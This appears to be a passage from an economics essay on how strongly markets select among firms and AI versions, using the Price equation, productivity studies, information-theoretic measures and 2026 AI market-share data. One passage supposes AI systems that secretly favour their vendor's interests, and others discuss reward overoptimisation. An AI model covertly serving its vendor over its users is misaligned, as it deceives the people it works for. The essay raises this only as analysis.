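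The equation also covers the case where a product's successor keeps only part of its advantage. Suppose each vendor replaces its version with one that keeps half of the old version's distance from the average of 3.40. The scores become 2.7, 3.7 and 4.7. With the new shares, the average is 3.48, so half the gain from selection is lost. The first term is still 0.16, but the second is now −0.08. If the new versions kept none of the distance, the average would return to 3.40, even though vendor C would still have its new customers.

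Economists use equations closely related to the Price equation to study productivity. But the Price equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the numbers. The 0.16 would be the same whether customers chose vendor C for its score or its product came preinstalled on a popular phone.

The market may also have influenced the other 0.5. Vendors A and B may have improved because they saw customers leaving for vendor C. Selection's share of the change can therefore be much smaller than the market's total influence.

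The split also depends on what we count as a member of the population. Suppose a vendor with half the market retires a version that scores 2 and moves all its customers to a new one that scores 3, possibly without giving them a choice. The market average rises by 0.5. If we count vendors, the whole rise is change within a vendor, since no vendor gained or lost share. If we count versions, the whole rise comes from replacing one version with another, since neither version changed.

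### Where firms differ from organisms

Nelson and Winter knew that the comparison with biology is useful but imperfect. In their model, routines resemble genes and firms resemble the organisms that carry them. But Nelson notes that firms have no natural lifespan or size, so we have to weight them by their sales instead of counting them. More importantly, "firms are not stuck with their routines" as organisms are with their genes. Firms deliberately search for better routines and keep what they find. Winter and Nelson therefore combined Darwin's theory with that of the earlier naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

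Deliberate search can weaken selection. In the example of the two mills, mill B searches because it is losing money, so the firm with the worse technique has the stronger reason to improve. If it succeeds, the difference in costs shrinks, and selection slows before mill A has taken much of the market. Strong competition may therefore produce a lot of improvement but very little change in market shares.

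Nelson remarks that if we think firms fully understand their situation, apart from pure chance, we might as well replace the evolutionary model with a standard one in which they choose the best action. But historians of technology describe a process full of surprises and disagreements between experts. A firm can therefore search intelligently and still not know what it will find, so the outcome depends partly on market selection.

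Imitation can produce the same pattern as selection. Suppose firms never grow or shrink, but each one occasionally looks at a random rival. If the rival is more profitable, the firm copies its routine with a probability proportional to the difference in profits. The share of firms using each routine then follows the replicator equation exactly, with profit in place of growth. Someone who saw only the routines spreading could not tell whether successful firms had expanded or unsuccessful ones had copied them. The difference may not matter to a customer who just wants good cloth, but it does matter if some traits are easier to copy than others, because a successful firm that expands spreads all of its traits, while a rival may copy only the visible ones.

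In some sectors, profit is a poor guide to what survives. Nelson's examples are medicine and defence, because doctors and officers judge which technologies are good and politicians set their budgets. For the same reason, a model based on market selection could be wrong about AI systems that hospitals or armies buy.

Finally, conditions may change before selection has had much effect. The replicator equation implies that differences in growth add up over time, so opposite differences cancel out. If one vendor's growth rate is 20 percentage points above its rival's for a year and then 20 points below it for a year, their relative sales return to where they started. Two AI vendors that take turns releasing the better version could therefore swap customers for years without either making a lasting gain on the other.

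## How strongly do markets select among ordinary firms?

Selection changes an industry quickly only if its firms differ and the better ones grow much faster than the rest. Economists have measured both, mostly in manufacturing, where governments have collected records from individual factories for decades. They find wide differences between firms in the same industry, but only a weak tendency for the better firms to grow faster.

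### Measuring productivity

Productivity is the amount a producer makes from each unit of input. The simplest measure, labour productivity, divides output by the number of workers or the hours they work. This can mislead, because a worker with a better machine makes more. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides output by a combination of all the measured inputs. With only two inputs, a common formula is:

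TFP = output / (capital^a × labour^(1 − a))

Here a is capital's share of total costs. Suppose two brickworks have 100 workers each, and one makes 10 million bricks a year while the other makes 8 million. The first has 25% higher labour productivity, but it also has twice as much machinery. If a is 0.3, having twice the machinery multiplies its combined input of labour and capital by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Dividing 10 by 1.23 gives 8.1, against 8 for the second brickworks, so the extra machinery explains almost the whole gap.

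Most surveys record a firm's sales in money rather than physical units. A brickworks that charges twice as much per brick as an otherwise identical one therefore looks twice as productive, even if it can charge more only because it has no competitor nearby. Economists call sales per unit of input "revenue productivity" and physical output per unit of input "physical productivity".

### How wide the gaps are

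Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that almost every study has found "enormous and persistent measured productivity differences", even within narrowly defined industries. In his own 2004 work, Syverson ranked the plants in each US manufacturing industry by total factor productivity (TFP) and compared the plant at the 90th percentile with the one at the 10th. The average gap was 0.651 in natural logarithms, which means the more productive plant made about 1.92 times (e^0.651) as much from the same measured inputs. This comparison leaves out the best and worst tenth of plants.

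Syverson told the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute that American factories are not unusual in this respect. In China and India, the ratio is above five to one. Since 2019, the U.S. Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have also published regular figures in an experimental series, *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*. The series covers manufacturing from 1987 to 2021 and confirms that the differences are large. In 2025, the agencies added retail, with figures for every fifth year from 1987 to 2017.

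Firms can differ in physical productivity even when a market is working well. An efficient brickworks should expand, but to sell more bricks it has to cut its price. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) uses a model in which firms in an undistorted market expand until another dollar of inputs would bring in the same revenue everywhere. The best firm may still make twice as many bricks as its rivals from the same inputs, but because it sells them at a lower price, its revenue productivity (revenue per unit of inputs) is the same as theirs. Gaps in revenue productivity therefore suggest that something, such as a subsidy or a shortage of credit, is keeping capital and workers in the wrong firms.

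Hsieh and Klenow calculated that manufacturing TFP would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if capital and labour moved between factories until these gaps were no wider than in the United States. According to lecture slides by Klenow (2022), American manufacturing was about 2.3 times as productive as China's in 1998, and misallocation accounted for a factor of 1.5, or roughly half the difference, since 1.5 × 1.5 is about 2.3. Misallocation accounted for about a third of the difference between India and the United States.

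### Why lasting gaps suggest weak selection

If more productive firms reliably outgrew less productive ones, wide productivity gaps between them should not matter for long, because the less productive firms would come to make very little of the industry's output. If two plants started at the same size and one doubled relative to the other every five years, it would be 16 times as large after 20 years.

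But competition can select strongly among firms even when the gaps between them are wide every year, because new firms and new discoveries can create differences as fast as competition removes them. This happens in Nelson and Winter's model. To tell whether selection is strong or weak, economists have to follow individual firms and see which ones grow.

### Do productive firms grow faster?

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection*, did this for Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using records from around 1990 to 2004. They estimated how much of the variation in one measure of performance another could explain. To smooth out good and bad years, they also averaged each firm's results over periods of four or five years, which gave these figures for the average industry:

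| Link | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity to profitability | 36% | 27% |
| Profitability to sales growth | 8% | 7% |
| Productivity to sales growth | 4% | 3% |

In Nelson and Winter's model, efficient firms make more profit, invest it and grow. In the Italian and French data, efficient firms mostly earned more but didn't get much bigger. Coad (2007), in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, found that higher past profits among 9,721 French manufacturers led to faster growth in sales and employment, but slower growth in value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services).

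The method Bottazzi and colleagues used compares each firm's performance with its own average. If one firm is always better than its rivals and always grows faster, the method attributes the difference to unexplained features of the firm. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues corrected for this weakness in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), a study of 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. After this correction, productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in growth in the median industry. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms grew in years when their productivity improved, but firms that were consistently more productive than their rivals grew hardly any faster.

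Even the link between rising productivity and firm growth may not reflect selection. When a factory receives a rush of orders, the same workers sell more, so sales and output per worker rise together. Dosi and colleagues concluded that past growth did not predict later productivity, but this cannot rule out growth affecting productivity within the same year. Coad, Rao and Tamagni found in *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms* that rises in productivity had no strong association with later growth, as we would expect if a rush of orders had raised both.

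These percentages are easy to misread, because a small share of explained variation can still produce fast selection. If productivity explains 4% of the variation in growth, the correlation between them is √0.04, or 0.2. In France, growth rates within an industry have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the logarithm of labour productivity has one of about 0.5. Selection changes average productivity by the covariance of the two:

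0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

That would be a gain of 2% a year, which is a lot for a manufacturing industry. An industry can shift steadily towards better firms even when most of each firm's growth depends on luck and other influences.

A more direct test splits an industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and movement of workers between them, much as the Price equation does. Dosi and colleagues found that in the median industry, movement of workers between existing firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means workers moved, on balance, to less productive firms. Nearly all the improvement happened within firms, and selection was not consistently stronger in the United States and Britain, despite their reputation for freer markets.

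### Survival of the profitable

Competition can also act by closing firms. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson asked whether it closes the inefficient ones or the unprofitable ones. They chose 11 fairly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes and ice, because the makers reported quantities as well as sales. With both figures, they could separate a plant's efficiency from the price it charged.

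The more efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue productivity understated their advantage. Efficiency helped a plant survive, but demand, meaning how much customers would buy from that plant at a given price, mattered more. Wet concrete can't be transported far, so an inefficient plant that is the only supplier in a town with a building boom may outlast a more efficient plant elsewhere. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson concluded that markets select on profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency.

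New firms may be different. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed a group of new American firms and found that productivity modestly predicted survival, while profitability did not predict it. This may be because many young firms lose money while they get established, so a loss is a poor predictor of closure.

### Selection can weaken over time

Since the 1980s, American workers have moved between employers less as firms expand and contract. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to firms responding less to productivity. It found that a given difference in productivity now had less effect on how many people a business employed, even though productivity had become more volatile, which gave firms more reason to expand or contract. In the paper's 2018 draft, the response of young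 high-technology firms after 2000 was about two thirds of its 1990s peak overall, and only half in manufacturing.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* column reasonably cautioned that the years after 2000 include the Great Recession, when even a very productive firm might have put off hiring, while the earlier years include nothing comparable. Still, the strength of selection evidently varies, even within one country.

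### An experiment in Indian textile mills

All these studies observe firms that differ in many ways at once. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues instead gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that did not get the full advice. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2011 and involved only 17 firms.

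The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, because the mills made fewer defective goods, worked more efficiently and kept less stock. An earlier draft put the gain at 11%. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had also opened more plants, so higher productivity did make them grow.

These practices were profitable, so if the as-if argument were right, firms without them would already have gone out of business. Bloom and colleagues concluded that many owners did not know about the practices or doubted that they would be profitable. Badly managed firms survived competition because well-managed ones could not expand enough to replace them. Owners were reluctant to trust outsiders with a mill, so the number of family members available as managers limited how many mills a firm could run.

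### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the measured gap is error. If a factory reports its sales in dollars on a form that asks for thousands of dollars, it looks a thousand times as productive as it is. Hsieh and Klenow warned that such mistakes can look like misallocation, as Rotemberg and White (2017) point out. Census staff correct many suspicious answers, and Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the corrected American data with the factories' original reports. Even after they discarded the most extreme values, American industry's measured efficiency in allocating resources was about five times as high in the corrected data as in the original reports for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high for 2012. If one country corrects its data more thoroughly than another, its markets will look better relative to the other country's than they are.

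But a mistake on a form usually affects one year, while Klenow's slides list persistence among the main facts about these gaps. Another explanation is the cost of adjustment. It takes years to build a factory and train its workers, so a firm that has just become more productive will be too small for a while. This too can explain a temporary gap, but not why firms that have been ahead for years hardly outgrow the rest.

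Differences between products are a better explanation of the weak link between productivity and growth. Dosi and colleagues point out that official statistics put Fiat, Audi and Ferrari in the same industry, although they do not compete for the same customers. Ferrari may earn far more revenue per worker than Fiat without taking any of its sales. Selection could be strong among makers of small cars and among makers of sports cars, but a study that pooled the two groups would still find almost no selection. This would also explain why changes in productivity matter more than levels, since a firm that improves gains on its actual rivals. Dosi and colleagues present this as a conjecture, because testing it requires data on separate products.

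Firms also differ in intangible assets, such as know-how, which the TFP formula does not count as inputs. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American factories for *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017) and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, research and development for a similar share, and information technology for half as much. These differences help explain why some factories are more productive, but not why less productive competitors survive. About 40% of the variation in management was between factories of the same firm, and competition between firms cannot easily remove a badly managed factory whose owner also has well-managed ones.

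### Entry, exit and the long run

Studies of growth among existing firms miss much of the effect of competition. About half of new firms close within five years. Dosi and colleagues could not tell firms that had closed from firms with missing records, so their figures for reallocation exclude entry and exit. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones. Existing shops barely improved on average. A successful chain can copy its methods fairly quickly by opening new shops, which may be why selection contributed so much more to productivity growth in retailing than in manufacturing.

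Recent work also suggests that reallocation matters over long periods, though it does not always favour the most productive firms. *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion* (Kondziella, 2026) uses Swedish data from 1997 to 2017 to build a model in which the productivity gap between firms widens. In the model, business shifts towards the more productive firms, which raises the level of productivity, although long-run growth slows. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that moderately productive firms expanded their buildings and equipment faster than either the least or the most productive. A 1% rise in productivity dispersion went with a fall of 0.06 percentage points in an industry's growth rate. Wider productivity differences speed up selection only if they lead more productive firms to grow faster,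 and the most productive Canadian firms did not grow fastest.

### What is different about AI

Some of the obstacles in these studies should be weaker for AI vendors. An Indian mill owner who wanted to expand had to find someone to run the next mill, and the second mill might be worse than the first. A vendor with a popular version can run more copies of the same weights, which will behave identically. AI vendors also aren't isolated from competitors as some concrete plants are, because customers in most countries can reach several vendors over the internet. Many customers can try two versions on the same task before choosing. Customers should therefore be able to switch to a better version faster than buyers switch to a better factory.

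Vendors still need enough chips to serve new customers, so the vendor with the best version may not be able to grow fastest. Similarly, *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds that among ordinary firms, productivity rises with revenue only up to about the 90th percentile and then falls. The very largest firms stand out because their output keeps pace better as they add inputs.

Other features of AI markets should make selection weaker than in manufacturing. An AI vendor can lose its lead within months when a competitor releases a new version, whereas a factory can stay ahead of its rivals for years. Investors may also keep funding a vendor that is losing money and customers, which would further weaken the link between profit and growth, a link that was already weak in Italy and France. If programmers, students and people looking for company want different things from AI, vendors may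 barely compete for some customers, much as Fiat barely competes with Ferrari. Customers may also not notice which version is better, because an answer to a legal question is harder to judge than a load of bricks.

Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that much of the selection among technologies and product lines happens inside firms, when managers replace an old process with a better one. AI vendors do this too when they withdraw a version and move its users to the next one.

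## How is the strength of selection measured in bits?

Studies of factories measure selection by how closely growth follows productivity. That method does not work for a breeder choosing among seedlings or a vendor choosing among finished training runs, because neither choice involves sales. Bits provide a common scale because one bit is one halving of the set of candidates, whatever they are. But there are at least three ways to count bits, and their results can differ almost tenfold for what looks like the same choice.

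### How rare was the result?

The simplest measure comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and asks what fraction are at least as good as the one obtained:

optimization power = −log₂(fraction of candidates at least as good)

A buyer who picks the best of four products exerts 2 bits of selection, because −log₂(1/4) = 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of getting the second best of eight outcomes, which is also 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

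Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of candidates to search. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this to finding collaborators. Finding a one-in-a-million person takes about 20 bits, and testing everybody on Earth would provide little more than 30.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A thief who opens a safe on the first guess scores the same as one who tries every combination. Ignoring attempts is convenient for studying markets, because nobody knows how hard each customer looked. A bigger problem is that the score depends on what counts as a candidate. If a shop that sells four products adds four more so bad that nobody would buy them, a customer who picks the best product scores 3 bits instead of 2 for the same choice.

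### How far did the mix change?

The second measure, relative entropy (also called KL divergence), compares the mix of candidates before and after selection. If p is a candidate's share before selection and q is its share afterwards:

relative entropy = sum of q × log₂(q/p)

In the earlier example of three vendors, market shares went from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 46%, 30% and 24%. The relative entropy is only about 0.008 bits, even though vendor C's sales grew by 30% and vendor A's did not grow at all. If vendor C had taken the whole market, the relative entropy would have been log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits.

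According to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), when differences in growth are small, relative entropy in bits is roughly the variance in growth relative to the average, divided by 1.39. Doubling the differences therefore gives about four times as many bits, much as in Fisher's theorem.

AI developers use relative entropy to study best-of-n sampling, in which a network produces n answers to a question and the user gets the one that scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this formula:

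relative entropy = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 4, the result is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats, or 0.92 bits.

The formula comes from ranking every answer the network could give on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The chance that four random answers all rank below u is u⁴, so the winner's rank has a probability density of 4u³, compared with 1 for a single random answer. Relative entropy is the average of log(4u³) over the possible winners. That equals log 4 plus three times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/4.

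The result is less than 2 bits because the best of four random answers has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of falling outside the top quarter of all possible answers. If the network instead kept producing answers until one came from the top quarter, the relative entropy would be exactly 2 bits, and the first two measures would agree.

Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a network gives one of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Because there are only two equally likely answers, the relative entropy cannot exceed 1 bit however many times the network answers, but the formula gives 5.2 bits for 100 answers. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely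 comes up twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derived the same bound with a more general method that also covers systems whose output varies continuously.

A market with few products resembles the two-answer example. If two products start with equal shares, customers' choices amount to at most 1 bit of selection, even if customers read a hundred reviews of each product.

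### How much do buyers learn about a hidden trait?

Buyers often care about something they cannot observe, such as how reliable a product will be in two years, and have to rely on a signal such as a test score. The third measure, mutual information, is the amount that the signal reveals about the hidden trait. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and r is the correlation between them:

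information = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the score carries about 0.21 bits about reliability. A correlation of 0.9 would give 1.2 bits, and zero correlation would give none. At 0.5, knowing the score reduces the variance in a buyer's estimate of reliability by a quarter. A purchase based on the score alone cannot carry more information about reliability than the score does.

More tests help, but each adds less than the one before. If each test has a correlation of 0.5 with reliability and its errors are independent of the others, twelve tests together provide about 1.2 bits, less than six times as much as one test provides. If all the tests make the same mistake, repeating them adds nothing.

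The blog post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows, however, that there is no upper limit on how narrow a result one bit of information can make possible. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and two keys. One key makes the machine follow the switches, and the other scrambles them. One bit of information about which key to use lets the owner reliably get one exact setting out of 2¹⁰⁰.

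### The dispute over evolution's speed limit

Biologists have measured selection in bits for decades. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information in an organism's genes as the negative logarithm of the probability that they would arise by chance. A species then gains information at a rate proportional to the fitness it loses while better genes replace worse ones. Kimura's estimate of this loss implies a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation, and roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

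Yudkowsky popularized a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one child in eight, which is 3 bits of selection. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation, divided among all the genes under selection. Selection also has to remove the damage that copying errors do to genes. Yudkowsky calculated that, at one error per 100 million letters of DNA, selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

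Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation, which did not give the expected result. Another programmer, Wei Dai, found that as copying errors became rarer, the amount of information a population could maintain rose much faster than Yudkowsky's formula allowed. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, but not the broader view that evolution gains information slowly.

The physicist David MacKay had already argued that a population can gain much more information per generation with sex than without it. In MacKay's model, each gene has a good and a bad form, an organism's fitness is the number of good ones, and the fitter half of each generation survives. If offspring differ from their parents only through mutation, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sex, the gain in bits is of the order of the square root of the number of genes.

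Suppose there are 10,000 genes, and an individual has the good version of half of them on average. The number of good genes has a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population has about 40 more good genes than average. The survivors' offspring mix their parents' genes, so they vary widely too, and selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. Nearly all the genes become good within a few hundred generations, a rate of dozens of bits per generation. Keeping half the population is a one-bit choice for each survivor, but sex combines the good genes of many survivors.

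Robert Worden derived a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation in 1995. He later objected that MacKay's model was unrealistic because the effects of real genes do not simply add up. Hledík and colleagues have proved a limit without assuming that they do. They measured the cost of selection by the relative entropy between the parents that reproduce and a random sample of the population. The information a population gains in a generation cannot exceed this cost multiplied by the number of parents. For a population of size N, this limit can be up to N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's.

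A population can approach the new limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If a good gene appears in one organism and only that organism reproduces, the gene takes over in a single generation, but the population gains only 1 bit per unit of cost. Most of the cost comes from making the gene spread quickly, which does not affect how common it ends up. Weak selection on many genes has a much lower cost. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection on 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, at a cost of about 0.001 bits per generation. They calculate that a population could in theory gain information equal to a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened.

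The slower, asexual case is a better guide to customers choosing among AI systems, because a customer must choose a whole version and cannot combine one version's honesty with another's programming skill. A vendor can approximate this by copying the best features of several rivals, but that is imitation rather than selection. Because there are only a few vendors, even the more generous limit would allow little selection.

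### A narrow choice may not matter much

Bits measure how narrow a choice was, and a narrow choice can make little difference. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem in which half of all the solutions are worth at least 99% of the maximum. One bit is enough to find one of these, and another 100 bits can add at most 1% of the maximum. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in one position and destroys it in the other, and setting it correctly takes only one bit.

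To estimate how selection affects a market, we also need to know how widely the candidates vary in the trait that matters. If the score is normally distributed, choosing the best of four candidates raises it by about one standard deviation. Depending on the size of the standard deviation, that could be a large improvement or too small for customers to notice.

A choice among products also selects on all their traits at once. If eight products start with equal shares, customers' choices can supply at most 3 bits of selection. When traits such as price, speed, accuracy and tone are unrelated to each other, the bits of selection on each trait cannot add up to more than the total. If buyers choose mostly on price, little selection is therefore left for the other traits.

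### Traits that buyers cannot observe

Suppose some AI systems secretly favour their vendor's interests, and this tendency has no connection with anything buyers can see, including price and brand. The market then exerts zero bits of selection on it. More customers, or customers who compare products more carefully, would not help, because their choices would still be unrelated to the trait. (Zero correlation is enough to guarantee this if the variables are normal. In general, the trait has to be independent of everything buyers observe.)

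The trait can still become more or less common by luck. If one of four vendors takes over the market, its hidden faults spread with it, even though it was no more likely to have those faults than the other three. Hledík and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of different outcomes with and without selection, because in a single outcome, luck could look like selection.

If the hidden trait is somewhat correlated with what buyers see, selection acts on it weakly. Suppose a buyer picks the highest-scoring of four products, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with reliability. On average, the chosen product's score is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and its reliability is half as far above. The relative entropy is 0.92 bits for the score but only about 0.2 bits for reliability.

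Stronger selection on the score does not always improve the hidden trait. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* treats a score as the sum of true value and error. If the error is independent of true value and very large errors are rare enough, selecting for the score can raise true value without limit. But if extreme errors are relatively common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a system can score arbitrarily high with almost no gain in true value, because the highest scores come mostly from error.

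Selection can even make the hidden trait worse. OpenAI trained networks on tasks such as summarizing text, using a program's predictions of human preferences as the score. The true objective typically improved at first but began to fall at a relative entropy of around 10 nats, or 14 bits. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 answers to each question to reach that point.

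## Does the AI market act on vendors, models or versions?

How strongly the AI market selects depends on whether we count vendors, models or versions. Most of the AI versions that sold well in late 2025 had lost nearly all their market share a year later, but the top vendors were the same. A market can therefore select strongly among versions while barely changing the mix of vendors.

### Vendors' market shares

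Ramp, an American company that runs corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses, can see which AI vendors its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which had gained 2.2 percentage points in a month. In total, 56.8% paid for AI. Since the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, at least 28.6% of customers (85.4 − 56.8), or half of those that buy AI, must have paid both.

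Anthropic's lead is recent. In May 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4% of businesses in April to OpenAI's 32.3%. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. These figures should not be compared with October's, because *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives Ramp figures for May that are nearly 7 points higher for both vendors, which suggests that Ramp changed how it calculates them.

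Ramp's sample includes more than 70,000 organisations, but it leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other payment systems. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) points out that the sample also undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini bundled with their office software.

Customer counts can also be a poor guide to sales. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% is about $10,200. A vendor could lose half its customers with little effect on its revenue, or lose most of its revenue while keeping nearly all its customers. In October, Anthropic gained customers while OpenAI's share stayed flat, but spending on OpenAI's versions grew 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

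The biggest spenders also resemble each other. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Selection among vendors therefore depends heavily on what a small group of programmers want. If their needs change together, market shares could move quickly even if most customers' preferences stay the same.

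Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimates shares of spending instead. It covers what businesses spend on APIs, the connections through which a company's own software uses a vendor's versions. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. If we put all the other vendors together, at 12% and then 5%, the relative entropy between the two years is:

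0.55 log₂(0.55/0.40) + 0.31 log₂(0.31/0.27) + 0.09 log₂(0.09/0.21) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.12) ≈ 0.14 bits

So selection among vendors came to about a seventh of a bit that year, even though Google lost more than half its share. Google's API sales probably still grew. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold, and if API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled (5.4 × 9/21 ≈ 2.3).

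Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures warrant some caution. They draw on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. An earlier survey of large companies by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. The two surveys cover different dates and buyers, and both found Anthropic gaining, but we do not know vendors' shares very precisely.

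### How easily buyers switch

Ramp describes the cost of switching between AI vendors as minimal. It found that 52% of the businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor.

Market shares can also change a lot when few customers switch vendors. In mid-2025, Menlo found that only 11% of teams had recently changed vendor, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Yet OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%. Spending had more than doubled in the previous six months, so newcomers could grow by winning new business, and a vendor could lose half its share without losing a customer.

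Switching is harder when a company has built a product around one version. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said that their company had replaced the version inside a working application in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Among those that had:

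- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond the change itself, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% said that it took almost no effort.
- 45% found that the application performed worse and had to rework it, or went back to the old version.

Changing versions is difficult because engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit the one they started with. Some companies also train a version further on their own examples, but that training does not carry over to a replacement, so PayPal now does less of it. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer version will give better results, when it may just behave differently.

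The survey did not ask whether the new version came from a different vendor, so a customer who stays with one vendor may face much the same work at every upgrade as one who switches. That work makes it hard to leave a version, but it protects the vendor much less, because a customer who has to rebuild an application anyway might as well try a rival.

Many buyers use several vendors' models at the same time, which is called *multihoming*. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied it from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to hundreds of versions. Two popular programming applications and two chat applications all used a mix of models. In both programming applications, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, even though Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a standard programming test.

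Multihoming, or using more than one vendor at once, makes selection more gradual. A business that pays two vendors can move a tenth of its work from one to the other without opening or closing an account, and it can choose a different version for each kind of task. Multihoming also helps the second-best vendor survive, since that vendor can keep the tasks it does well.

### How fast a version loses its share

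The most detailed evidence on versions also comes from OpenRouter. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed 358 versions from 41 vendors between February 2024 and October 2026. They collected weekly sales, prices and standard test scores for each version, and combined the test scores into a single scale of capability. They called a version "frontier" if its capability was in the top tenth of versions on sale when it arrived.

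The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96% in a year, counting from its fourth week to leave out the launch. Its weights did not change during that time, and vendors seldom changed the price of a version once it was on sale.

The losses were much smaller in dollars. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept 8% of its share could earn nearly as much as before. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned 8% less. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than the leading vendors' total revenue. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

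To explain these losses, Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of how buyers choose. Each version has an appeal that rises with its capability k and falls with its price p, and its share of usage is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer:

appeal = e^(θk) × p^(−λ)

They estimate that θ is 2.74 when k is in standard deviations, so at the same price, a version one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times as much use (e^2.74). They estimate that λ is 0.69, so doubling a version's price would cut its appeal by about 38%. The estimate of λ is less reliable, because expensive versions may have advantages that the tests don't measure, and the authors' other methods give values up to about 2.

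If prices stay the same, we can differentiate the formula to see how a version's share s changes:

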